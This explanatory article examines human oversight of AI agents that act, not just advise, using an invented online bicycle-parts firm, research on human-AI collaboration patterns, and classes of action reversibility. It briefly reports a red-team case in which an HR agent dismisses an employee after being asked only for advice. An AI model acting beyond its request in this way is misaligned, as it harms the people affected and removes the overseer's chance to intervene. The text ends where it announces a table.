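# Human oversight when AI moves from advising to acting: collaboration patterns and reversibility

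## What changes when AI acts instead of advising

Human oversight of AI covers how people monitor, check, interrupt or override an automated system. Much of the research on it concerns systems that give advice. A common laboratory set-up is the judge-advisor system, in which a person makes a first judgment, sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, participants read a profile of a person, predicted one of two outcomes, saw what the AI predicted and why, and predicted again. The researchers measured reliance by comparing each participant's first and second predictions. In such an experiment, the AI's output has no effect unless the participant acts on it, so wrong advice does no harm if the participant ignores it.

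Developers now connect language models to software that turns their output into an edited file, a payment or a message to a customer. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a model becomes a consequential agent when the systems around it let its outputs alter something outside the model.

Advisory AI produces a recommendation, prediction or draft that has no outside effect until a person acts on it. The lowest level of laboratory autonomy in the chemistry review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) is advisory in this sense, because the system proposes actions and a human selects and carries out every one. In single-turn use, a person makes one request and gets one answer, which they may use, change or discard. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to change things outside the conversation,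 usually over many steps.

Companies and researchers use the word "agent" loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that searches the web for an hour and returns a memo could meet either definition. For oversight purposes it is still advisory, because the memo has no effect until somebody acts on it.

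The memo also shows that a task's length is separate from the authority it requires, and Zhu and Cai treat the two as independent dimensions. Writing the memo takes many steps but no authority to change anything. A bot that refunds an order on a one-line request needs that authority but may take only one step. A longer task gives the AI more chances to make errors, and giving it authority to act removes the person who could have caught an error before it did damage.

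### A customer-service agent

In this invented example, a small firm sells bicycle parts online. Last year, employees pasted customers' complaints into a chat assistant, which suggested a reply and perhaps a refund. The employees then sent the reply and issued any refund themselves. This year, the firm runs an agent that reads customer accounts, edits records, issues refunds, emails customers and deletes duplicate accounts. The agent handles 1,000 refund requests a month.

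*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to describe what changes when AI acts instead of advising. It divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Sheridan and Verplank had earlier ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels. Treating the stages separately lets a designer automate one part of a job heavily and leave another to people.

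| Stage | Chat assistant at the firm | Agent at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The employee finds the account and pastes in the details | The agent opens the account |
| Analysing it | The assistant compares the complaint with the refund policy | The agent does the same |
| Choosing an action | The assistant suggests, the employee chooses | The agent chooses |
| Acting | The employee issues the refund and sends the email | The agent does both |

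Some chat assistants search for information themselves, which is part of the first stage. They are still advisory because the person carries out the last stage. An agent can carry out all four stages, but it doesn't have to. For example, the firm could let it read accounts and calculate refunds but have an employee issue them.

The table slightly overstates the employee's control at the third stage, because a person may formally make the decision but do little of the choosing. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research showing that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval.

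Another step, the trigger, comes before the first row. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), a paper on decisions in companies, splits any action that alters the world into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with possible controls after the decision and after the execution. A person or an AI system can carry out each part. With the chat assistant, the trigger was an employee asking a question. An incoming email can trigger the agent, so a decision may be under way without anyone at the firm knowing.

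### One error, with and without a person in between

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's output is wrong, *m* the probability that the person fails to catch a wrong output and acts on it, and *D* the damage if the wrong action goes ahead. For advice, the expected harm per case is

$$p \times m \times D$$

and for an agent with no gate in front of its actions it is

$$p \times D.$$

Harm from advice needs two failures, the AI's and the person's. With the agent, the AI's error is enough.

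Suppose the firm's AI gets 2% of refunds wrong, an employee misses a quarter of those errors, and a wrong refund costs £60 (all invented figures). With the chat assistant, the firm's expected loss is 0.02 × 0.25 × 60 = £0.30 per request, or £300 a month. With the agent, no employee catches the errors, so the expected loss is £1.20 per request, or £1,200 a month. The AI makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so a comparison of accuracy alone would miss this difference.

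The factor *m* is the share of wrong outputs that the employee misses, so a low overall rate of disagreement with the AI gives little information about it. It depends on how plausible the errors look and how much time the employee has. If the employee approves everything, *m* is 1, the two expressions are equal, and the firm is in effect running an ungated agent that is slowed by the review step. How well people catch AI errors is an empirical question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several known reasons why people often miss these errors, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

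An approval gate is a point at which the agent stops until somebody allows or refuses the proposed action. Adding one puts an *m* back into the second expression, but it may be a worse *m* than the old one. An employee who sees a refund as one line in a queue may not know the case, as they would have if they had looked up the order and read the complaint before asking for advice.

Sometimes *m* disappears without anyone deciding to remove it. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) points out that designers built recommender systems around human perception and judgment, but that AI agents can now receive the recommendations and act on them. This can happen even though the recommender itself still only gives advice. *m* can also disappear when an agent misreads its instructions. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) cite an example from Microsoft's AI red team, which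 tests systems by attacking them, in which a human-resources agent dismisses an employee when the user had asked only for advice about poor performance.

Both expressions are simplified: they assume that the assistant and the agent have the same *p* and that a wrong action does the same damage whoever takes it. An agent that misapplies a refund rule overnight may repeat the mistake many times before anyone arrives at work, so *D* can be larger for the agent. The expressions also leave out what the firm gains from speed and the mistakes that employees make on their own. They therefore show how much the employee contributed to safety when the AI only advised, but not whether the firm should use the agent.

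### What people could never take back in single-turn use

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish the informational failures of chatbots from the operational failures of agents. A chatbot's error, they write, is typically visible and recoverable, because the user notices it and corrects or discards the answer before anything outside the conversation changes. An agent's error may already have altered a record or moved money by the time anyone notices it.

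That is true of text nobody acts on, but not of all single-turn use. An employee at the firm who sends a drafted email promising a full refund cannot unsend it. A developer who asks for a command to tidy a folder, then pastes it in and runs it, may lose the files. If an answer contains another customer's home address, the reader has learned it before anyone thinks to delete the text. A person took the irreversible step in the first two cases, and in the third the step was reading, which hardly seems like an action.

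The optimistic account also depends on errors being visible. A user can discard a wrong answer only after recognising that it is wrong, and a false figure in a fluent answer may go unnoticed until the order has shipped.

Reversibility therefore depends on the action and its circumstances, not on whether the AI is advising in chat or acting itself. This helps the firm because its staff can apply much of what they already know to the agent's actions. They know that they can change a delivery address back, that they can't unsend an email, and that a deleted account may be difficult or impossible to restore, depending on the backups.

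When AI acts instead of advising, the employee no longer has a pause before the action. In single-turn use, she had to read the answer, switch to another window and act on it, and she could notice a mistake at each step. She also knew afterwards what she had done and roughly why. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian observe that an agent typically proceeds silently, without recording what information was missing or which assumption it made to fill the gap. If the firm wants a pause before the action and a record of the reasons for it, it has to build both into the process.

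### Errors over many steps

Chat also limited the number of errors that could happen between one human look and the next. An agent may take dozens of steps in that interval. If each step goes wrong with probability 1%, and errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39,$$

or about 39%. For 10 steps it is about 10%, and for 200 about 87%.

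Suppose the firm's agent checks 50 pairs of possible duplicate accounts each month and judges 1% of them wrongly (both figures invented). Each month, it would have a 39% chance of deleting at least one account it should have kept. If an employee reviewed each proposed deletion and caught three of every four errors, the rate of wrong deletions would fall to 0.25% per pair and the monthly chance to about 12%. This assumes the employee is as attentive at the fiftieth pair as at the first.

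*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task an AI can complete. If an AI completes each step correctly with probability *a*, it can go about ln *s* / ln *a* steps before its chance of a faultless run falls to *s*. That chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after nearly 700 steps at 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore allow much longer tasks, which is one reason firms delegate longer tasks as models improve. Because the tasks get longer, the risk per task need not fall.

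Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the formula simplifies by assuming that errors are independent, that they occur at a constant rate, and that the agent never corrects itself, so one mistake makes the whole run fail. Real agents violate all three assumptions.

An agent's errors may not be independent. If the firm's agent treats any two accounts with the same surname and postcode as duplicates, it will delete the accounts of several married couples in one month and perhaps none in the next. With an average error rate of 1% per step, the expected number of errors in 50 steps is 0.5 however the errors cluster. But the chance of at least one error could be anywhere from 1%, if all 50 steps always fail together, to 50%, if no run ever contains more than one error. If the total damage is the sum of the damage from each error, expected harm is the same throughout that range, but clustering replaces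 frequent small losses with rare large ones, which are harder for a small firm to absorb.

There is some evidence that an AI agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, which makes a second attempt a poor safeguard. METR, a research organisation, has run AI agents repeatedly on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of those data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. About 60% would be expected if the runs were independent.

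An agent's errors can also cause further errors, because an assumption it fails to verify at step two becomes the basis for step three. Sinha and colleagues tested a version of this by giving models a dictionary of words and numbers, asking for a running total each turn, and planting mistakes in the earlier answers. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were affected too, but models that reason at length before answering largely were not. The experiment supports this pattern, but it tested 2025 models on addition, so it gives no error rate for a present-day agent. Agents can limit the problem by correcting mistakes they notice, such as a wrong email address, but they cannot take back an email they have already sent.

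Researchers still dispute whether an AI agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant failure rate, which would give each agent a half-life measured in the time a human needs for the task. In 2026 he concluded instead that the rate declines. Zhao, in a single-author preprint, argues that the curves behind this conclusion cannot support it. If tasks have different but constant failure rates, an agent tends to fail the harder ones early, so the overall rate falls as mostly easier tasks remain, even though the rate within each task stays the same. Zhao used repeated runs to separate the two explanations and found no clear evidence of a declining rate for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results for five leading models pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, the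 result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The whole analysis also rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

An employee who watches the firm's agent complete forty steps without error may only have seen an easy case. Those steps do not show that the agent has become more reliable since it started, and the next one could delete an account.

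## Start from the patterns used with advisory AI and what each depends on

A collaboration pattern is a fixed division of work between a person and an AI that sets who proposes, decides and acts, and in what order. Researchers have tested several patterns with advisory AI, and a firm that moves to an agent may keep using one without checking whether it still fits. Each pattern depends on conditions that held automatically while the AI only gave advice, so designers rarely had to state them.

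*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) reviews 105 articles on experiments in which people made decisions with AI help. It splits each experiment into steps, such as the AI predicting an outcome or the person asking for information, and identifies seven recurring patterns in 131 sequences of steps. Some sequences contain more than one pattern. In 67 sequences, the AI's answer appeared together with the problem. In 28, the person answered first and then saw the AI's answer. In 25, the person had to request help, and in 16, the AI supplied information that was not itself an answer. Two patterns appeared in nine sequences each: the person adjusted the AI's inputs or results, or one side could hand a decision to the other. In six, the AI led a dialogue.

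These counts show what researchers chose to test, mostly before mid-2023, not what companies do. They also mean that there is much more evidence about the first two patterns than about the rest.

### The AI recommends and the person decides

The bicycle-parts firm used this arrangement last year. The hope is that the employee and the assistant catch each other's mistakes and do better together than either would alone.

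*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper reports results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

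The second average hides two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a single experimental design that other researchers had used for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
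|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. If so, reviewers are least reliable on the tasks firms are most tempted to automate.

The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. Excluding outlying experiments reduced the second effect to −0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so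 the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Still, the direction of both effects was the same in two largely separate sets of studies, covering two generations of AI.

A firm may still have reason to keep its reviewer when the AI is more accurate. Most of these experiments scored accuracy or quality without weighting errors by the damage to a firm. An employee who wrongly overrules ten £5 refunds but stops a mistaken one of £3,000 lowers the accuracy rate but saves the firm money.

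Many designers have tried to improve the pattern by having the AI explain its recommendation, which should help the person tell good advice from bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that earlier successes came from tasks where the AI was far better than the person, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. They therefore chose tasks on which the two were about equally accurate: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. Of the 1,626 people they recruited online, some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

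In this setting the pairs did beat both partners. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence 89%. Adding an explanation of that answer gave 88%, and no form of explanation brought a significant gain on any of the tasks. In general, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people agree with it more in both cases. (Book reviews were a partial exception: explaining the AI's answer there helped somewhat even when the answer was wrong.)

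Participants also had more favorable conditions than most office workers. They earned a bonus for beating the AI's score, and they learned after every answer whether they had been correct, while an employee who approves a wrong refund may never find out.

In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though they had found no effect in 2024. Neither result necessarily conflicts with Bansal's. If an explanation mainly makes people agree with the AI more, it will raise their scores wherever the AI is the stronger partner, and in the newer studies the AI was well ahead on decision tasks. The 2026 comparison is also exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of factors they tested. An overseer needs to know how often people accept wrong output (*m* in the earlier formula), and a gain over unaided people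 does not show that *m* has fallen.

This pattern assumes that the recommendation has no effect until the person decides, that there is one decision to review, and that the person knows something the AI doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the last condition precise in a mathematical model of a person receiving AI advice. In the model, when the person's information overlaps heavily with the AI's, assistance is never the best arrangement, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. An employee who has taken the customer's phone call can add something to the assistant's suggestion, but one who has read only the same email as the assistant may mostly be counting the same evidence twice.

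### The person decides first, or asks for advice

A designer can change when the employee sees the assistant's suggestion. In one version, she reads the complaint and writes down the refund she thinks is due before she sees the assistant's figure, and she can then revise her own. In another, the assistant shows its figure only when she asks. Both versions are meant to make her think about the case before a suggestion can influence her, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing.

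In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared these designs in an online experiment with 199 participants. Each saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to click, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds. Another group had no AI. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove, on the meals where the AI was wrong.

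| Condition | Followed the wrong advice | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Made to think first (three designs together) | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | no advice given | 49% |

The remaining participants with AI, about a quarter in each condition, rejected the advice but then made a different mistake.

In the earlier formula, *m* fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which would cut the expected harm from bad advice by a quarter, a worthwhile gain for a small change of procedure. But participants who were made to think first still did much worse on these meals than people who had never seen the AI. The benefit was also less clear for the whole decision, which included picking the replacement. Of those made to think first, 26% followed the wrong advice, compared with 30% of the others, a difference that could be chance.

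Thinking first did not raise accuracy over all the meals either. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, those averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to about 67%. Participants who thought first seem to have rejected more bad advice but also some good advice. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a firm whose worst errors are expensive.

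Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more, which means a firm shouldn't expect the same effect from every employee.

Professionals may react differently from people recruited online. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who had first judged an X-ray themselves were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate. Committing to an answer can protect experts from bad advice but also make them reluctant to take good advice.

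Le and colleagues tested another way to keep the person thinking: withholding the recommendation. Participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price from features such as its age and location. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, while another saw no prediction, only the evidence for and against each of the three prices. The second group decided more accurately and followed the AI's mistakes less often, but disregarded its correct judgments slightly more often. At the bicycle firm, the assistant would list the facts for and against a refund and leave the conclusion to the employee.

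All of these designs depend on people having time to evaluate the AI's advice. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues then proposed giving people more time when the AI was less confident. Firms usually buy AI systems to save employees' time, so they will feel pressure to cut the time this pattern needs.

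Deciding first also requires material that the AI has not already selected. If the employee forms her view from the assistant's summary of the complaint, her answer comes first only formally. Advice on request also requires the person to know that a decision is pending. In most experiments this requirement was trivial to meet. Gomez and colleagues counted 14 sequences in which people asked the AI for an answer, and people could have finished without asking in only three of them.

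### The AI handles some cases and passes on the rest

In the fourth pattern, the AI decides the cases it is likely to get right and sends the rest to a person. A simple system sends a person every case in which its confidence falls below a fixed level. A more ambitious method, learning to defer, trains the system on people's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it learns where a person is likely to do better. The system may then keep a difficult case if people find that kind of case even harder.

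The rule behind the sorting is short. Let *a* be the AI's chance of being wrong on a particular case, *h* the employee's chance of being wrong on it, *D* the damage from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of the employee's time. Passing the case on is worthwhile when

$$a > h + \frac{c}{D}.$$

Suppose the employee gets 1% of such refunds wrong, her time costs £1.20 per case and a wrong refund costs £60 (invented figures again). The AI should pass her any case in which its chance of error exceeds 3%. If a wrong refund would cost £600, the threshold drops to 1.2%. The confidence level required of the AI should therefore depend on how much damage an error would do in that kind of case.

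The AI has to estimate *a*, and the pattern works only as well as that estimate. Bansal and colleagues' experiment provides a useful example, although it did not test deferral. The AI's confidence scores were at first poor guides to its errors, a common fault in neural networks, so the researchers corrected the scores using separate data. They then split each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence. Seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the less confident half. A system that deferred that half to people would have sent them seven of the eight errors, but they would have had to do half the work, and the eighth error would have gone through unchecked.

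There is little direct evidence on dividing the work between people and AI. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the two had separate, predetermined sub-tasks. The average effect was a gain over the better partner alone (*g* = 0.22), but the estimate was so uncertain that a sizeable loss was also possible. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two partners. The researchers stress that this is an association, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. Giving the partners different sub-tasks also differs from sorting whole cases by difficulty.

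Of the patterns used with advisory AI, this one is closest to running an agent. The AI's answer stands in every case it keeps, so *m* is 1 for those cases. In several of the studies that Gomez and colleagues reviewed, people who handed a decision to the AI neither saw its answer nor had a chance to supervise it afterwards. The arrangement usually remained advisory because the AI only labeled a picture or a document, and nothing further happened until someone used the label.

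Deferral depends on cases being separate, so that a mistake in a case the AI keeps can't affect a case it passes to a person. The person must also receive the deferred case unchanged. For example, a radiologist who gets a difficult scan from the AI sees the same scan she would have seen without it.

### The two work by dialogue

In the last pattern, which researchers call mixed initiative, either side can start the next exchange. The employee may ask the assistant why it suggests £40 and not £60, or tell it that the customer has already returned the parts. The assistant may ask whether the parts arrived damaged.

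The hard part for the AI is knowing when to speak. Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles of mixed initiative treat this as a matter of expected costs and benefits, given that the system is unsure what the user wants. Suppose a customer writes that her brake pads don't fit and asks the firm to "sort it out". The assistant thinks she wants a refund with probability *q* and otherwise a replacement. If preparing the wrong one wastes an amount *L*, and asking her costs *c* in delay and annoyance, then asking is better when

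$$(1-q) \times L > c.$$

With advisory AI, *L* is the cost of the minute an employee spends reading and discarding the wrong draft. If that minute costs 50p and a question costs £1, the assistant should always write the draft without asking. If a wrong guess means shipping the wrong parts, which costs £20, it should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. Guessing that made sense for a chat assistant therefore becomes expensive for an agent, even if its guesses are just as accurate.

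Gomez and colleagues found few experiments with real dialogue. In the six sequences they counted, the AI mostly led, asking for details and then proposing an answer. In one, people identifying birds agreed on features such as colour with the AI, one at a time, before checking the species it proposed. They could therefore catch an early mistake that a finished recommendation would have hidden. Six sequences are too few to show whether dialogue makes people better at catching errors.

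A dialogue depends on both parties being present and on the problem not changing while they talk. The AI must also recognise when it is unsure. Otherwise it won't ask, and the employee may take its silence for confidence.

### From supporting a decision to choosing the action

All five patterns concern decisions. Research on older automation, including aids for pilots and air traffic controllers, has studied how people are affected as machines take over more of the job. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it covered a later stage of the four described earlier or did more of the work within a stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

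More automation correlated with better performance while the system worked (0.51, from 16 experiments) and with worse performance when the system broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine). Both correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also chose the action.

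The −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, because the other four did not measure how people coped after a breakdown. It is also based on ranks, which show only the direction of a change, so a small drop in performance and a disastrous one count equally. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they consider the behaviour of those systems emergent and essentially unpredictable.

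The breakdown figure measures how well people take over when the automation stops. It would help the firm predict how its employees would handle refunds on a day when the agent was offline, after months in which they had issued none themselves. The experiments on overreliance are a closer match for the different task of spotting one wrong refund among hundreds of correct ones.

The trade-off worsened when systems went from analysing information to choosing an action, and a chat assistant that says "refund £60" is already past that point. Only designs that present evidence and leave the choice open, like the one Le and colleagues tested, stop short of it. Some of the loss in people's readiness may therefore begin when AI recommends actions, before it carries any out.

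### Which dependencies the firm's agent breaks

Suppose an email arrives at two in the morning from a customer whose brake pads don't fit. The agent finds two accounts with similar names, treats them as duplicates and deletes one. The remaining account shows a recent order, so the agent concludes the customer is within the refund period. It refunds her £60, adds a note that the refund was due, and emails her. An employee opens the case at nine. The accounts belonged to two different people, and the other customer had placed the recent order.

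The agent did not wait for the employee at any step, so the first condition to fail was that nothing happens before the employee decides. Suppose the firm makes the agent stop before each refund. The employee sees a request for £60, with correct arithmetic and an order date inside the refund period. But the mistake is in the deletion, which looked like housekeeping. The chat assistant's single recommendation contained everything at stake, whereas the agent spread the decision over several steps, so checking the refund, which looks like the most important step, does not reveal the mistake.

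The employee could investigate, but the account she would check now carries the agent's note, and the other customer's account is gone. In the chat arrangement, the AI could not change the records, so they were independent evidence. An agent that edits the records also changes the evidence for judging its work, unless the firm keeps a copy the agent cannot alter.

The firm could go further and have an employee make her own judgment before every step that changes something. If each of the 1,000 monthly requests involves five such steps and each judgment takes two minutes, she would spend about 167 hours a month on them, or roughly one full-time job. She would be doing nearly all the work that the firm bought the agent to do. Shorter judgments would reduce the hours, but the experiments with 10 and 25 seconds suggest that they would also make the check less effective. Attention also declines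 over a long run of harmless requests.

In principle, deferral and dialogue are better suited to an agent that acts, since both let it carry on with most of its work. They would still have failed in this case, because the agent was confident that the accounts were duplicates and so would not have passed the case on or asked. If its confidence had dropped at the refund, an account would already have been missing when the employee received the case.

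| Pattern | What it depends on | What happens to that with the firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends, the person decides | No effect before the decision; one identifiable decision; information the AI lacks | The refund goes out before anyone sees it. If the agent stops there, the deletion that caused the error has already happened |
| The person decides first, then sees the AI's view | Time to think; information independent of the AI | Judging every step takes about 167 hours a month, and the employee checks records that the agent has edited |
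| Advice only on request | A person who knows that a decision is pending | A customer's email starts the agent, so no employee is there to ask |
| The AI handles some cases and defers the rest | Confidence that tracks errors; separate cases; a deferred case that arrives untouched | The agent is confident and wrong, its error affects a second customer, and a case deferred late arrives already changed |
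| Dialogue, with either side taking the initiative | Both parties present; a situation that stands still; an AI that notices its own doubt | At two in the morning nobody can answer, and the agent fills the gap with an assumption and continues |

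## Sort the agent's actions by how far they can be undone

Nobody at the bicycle-parts firm has time to judge every step the agent takes, so the employee needs a way to choose which ones to check. The agent's confidence is a poor guide by itself, since the agent was confident about the two accounts it wrongly treated as duplicates. She can also consider how much of the damage the firm could repair if a step turned out to be wrong. Staff can often work that out before the agent runs, without knowing which steps will be mistakes.

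### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort an agent's actions into four classes in *Revisable by Design*. They studied users who change their minds while an agent is working, but the classes apply equally well to mistakes, because in both cases the agent has done something the user doesn't want. The classes cover only the world outside the agent, because software can always cut the agent's own memory of a task back to an earlier point.

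Here, exec(*a*) means the effect of action *a* on the world, exec(*b*) ∘ exec(*a*) means doing *a* and then *b*, and id means no change.

- A **no-effect action** changes nothing outside the agent, so exec(*a*) ≡ id. Reading a file is an example.
- A **restorable action** has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹, so exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id. Deleting a newly created file puts things back as they were.
- A **compensable action** has no exact inverse, but a further action leaves the world in a state the user can accept. Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee is an example.
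- An **irreversible action** has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", which is misleading. In computing, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, or exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*). They give that formula but also require that the action leave the world unchanged, which is a much stronger condition. Deleting account 4417 twice has the same effect as deleting it once, so the deletion is idempotent in the computing sense, but it may still be irreversible. Software documentation often marks operations as idempotent to tell programmers they can safely retry them, so anyone who sorted the firm's tools by that mark would put deletion in the safest class.

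The idea of compensation comes from databases. Long transactions can hold up shorter ones, so in *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database guarantees that either every part succeeds or it runs compensating transactions to amend the parts already completed. Other users can see and act on each part as soon as it finishes, so the database may have to compensate for that part instead of just restoring the earlier state. Customers and colleagues can also see an agent's unfinished work.

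### The cost that better planning cannot remove

Suppose the agent has carried out an action that the user doesn't want. According to Zhai and colleagues, a no-effect action leaves nothing to undo, and a restorable one can be undone by running the inverse, which typically takes little effort. A compensable action always leaves some loss, however capable the agent is. After an irreversible one, the user can no longer get everything she asked for.

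The proof is short because the result follows directly from the definitions. The argument still helps in deciding where to spend money. A better model may issue fewer wrong refunds, but it can't make a refund cheaper to recover once it has gone out. Zhai and colleagues argue that developers have to change the tools or the workflow to reduce that cost, for example by adding a way to cancel an order or moving irreversible steps to the end of the job.

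They also define a reversibility ratio for a task *T*:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{available tools that are no-effect or restorable}}{\text{all available tools}}$$

Two of the five tools the firm's agent has, those for reading accounts and editing records, count towards the ratio, so ρ is 0.4. If the firm can restore deleted accounts from a backup, the deletion tool counts too and ρ is 0.6.

Zhai and colleagues claim that an agent taking *n* steps should be expected to take at least (1 − ρ) × *n* compensable or irreversible steps. That would be true if agents used every tool equally often, but they don't. If a refund request takes seven reads, one edit, one refund and one email, two of the ten steps are compensable or irreversible, while the formula with ρ = 0.6 predicts at least four. The firm could raise ρ to 0.8 by giving the agent five more tools for reading, without making any customer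 safer. Counting the agent's calls is therefore more informative than counting its tools.

The experimental support for the ratio is modest. Zhai and colleagues had agents plan events, arrange travel and publish reports with simulated tools, changed the request partway through, and had a language model score the results from 1 to 5. When every tool was no-effect or restorable, an agent that undid its conflicting work averaged 3.70, while an agent that knew the final request from the start averaged 3.89. When only a quarter of the tools were no-effect or restorable, the averages were 2.92 and 3.36. The gap grew from 0.19 to 0.44, as the theory predicts, but it was 0.77 when three quarters of the tools were no-effect or restorable, so it did not grow steadily as the ratio fell.

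### What exact restoration requires

Whether an action has an exact inverse is easy to settle on paper. In a working business it depends on records, permissions and other people. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for calling an action restorable:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The person or account on whose behalf the agent acts can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
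- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log entry reading "address changed by agent, 02:14" doesn't meet the first condition because it leaves out the old address. An entry that includes the old address meets it, but the employee may lack permission to edit the record, or the courier may already have printed the label.

Four of Waghmare and Sufi's five levels correspond to the classes above. The fifth, "hard to recover", sits between compensable and irreversible. It covers recoveries that need another person, an outside process or an open-ended amount of work, as well as changes to access rights and passwords. If only the firm's IT contractor can restore a deleted account, they would rate the deletion as hard to recover, even with a perfect backup. Under the four-class scheme, the deletion is restorable, because somebody has the authority and the records to reverse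 it. A firm using that scheme therefore has to include the contractor's fee, and the chance that he is on holiday, when it estimates how much harm a mistake would do.

Researchers disagree about how to classify sent emails. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi rate any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Which classification fits depends on what is wrong with the email. A correction and an apology may be enough if it promises £60 when the customer is due £40, but they can't undo the disclosure of another customer's home address.

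An agent that writes freely could make either mistake, so the firm should treat its email tool as irreversible by default. Waghmare and Sufi likewise classify a tool by the broadest effect it could have, assign a lower class only to narrowly described uses, and treat any call they don't recognise as irreversible. The firm could reasonably put an email in a lower class if the agent filled in only an order number on a fixed template.

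### Residual loss

Two actions in the same class can differ enormously in cost. The residual loss is the expected loss from a wrong action after every available attempt at recovery:

$$L = r \times C + (1 - r) \times D$$

Here *r* is the chance that recovery works in time, *C* is the cost of a successful recovery, and *D* is the damage if the firm never recovers. The formula assumes that failed attempts cost nothing. If staff spend *C* whether or not they succeed, *L* is *C* + (1 − *r*) × *D*. *C* should include harm done before the mistake is fixed, such as a day when a customer could not log in.

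The table applies the formula to everything the firm's agent does, with invented figures.

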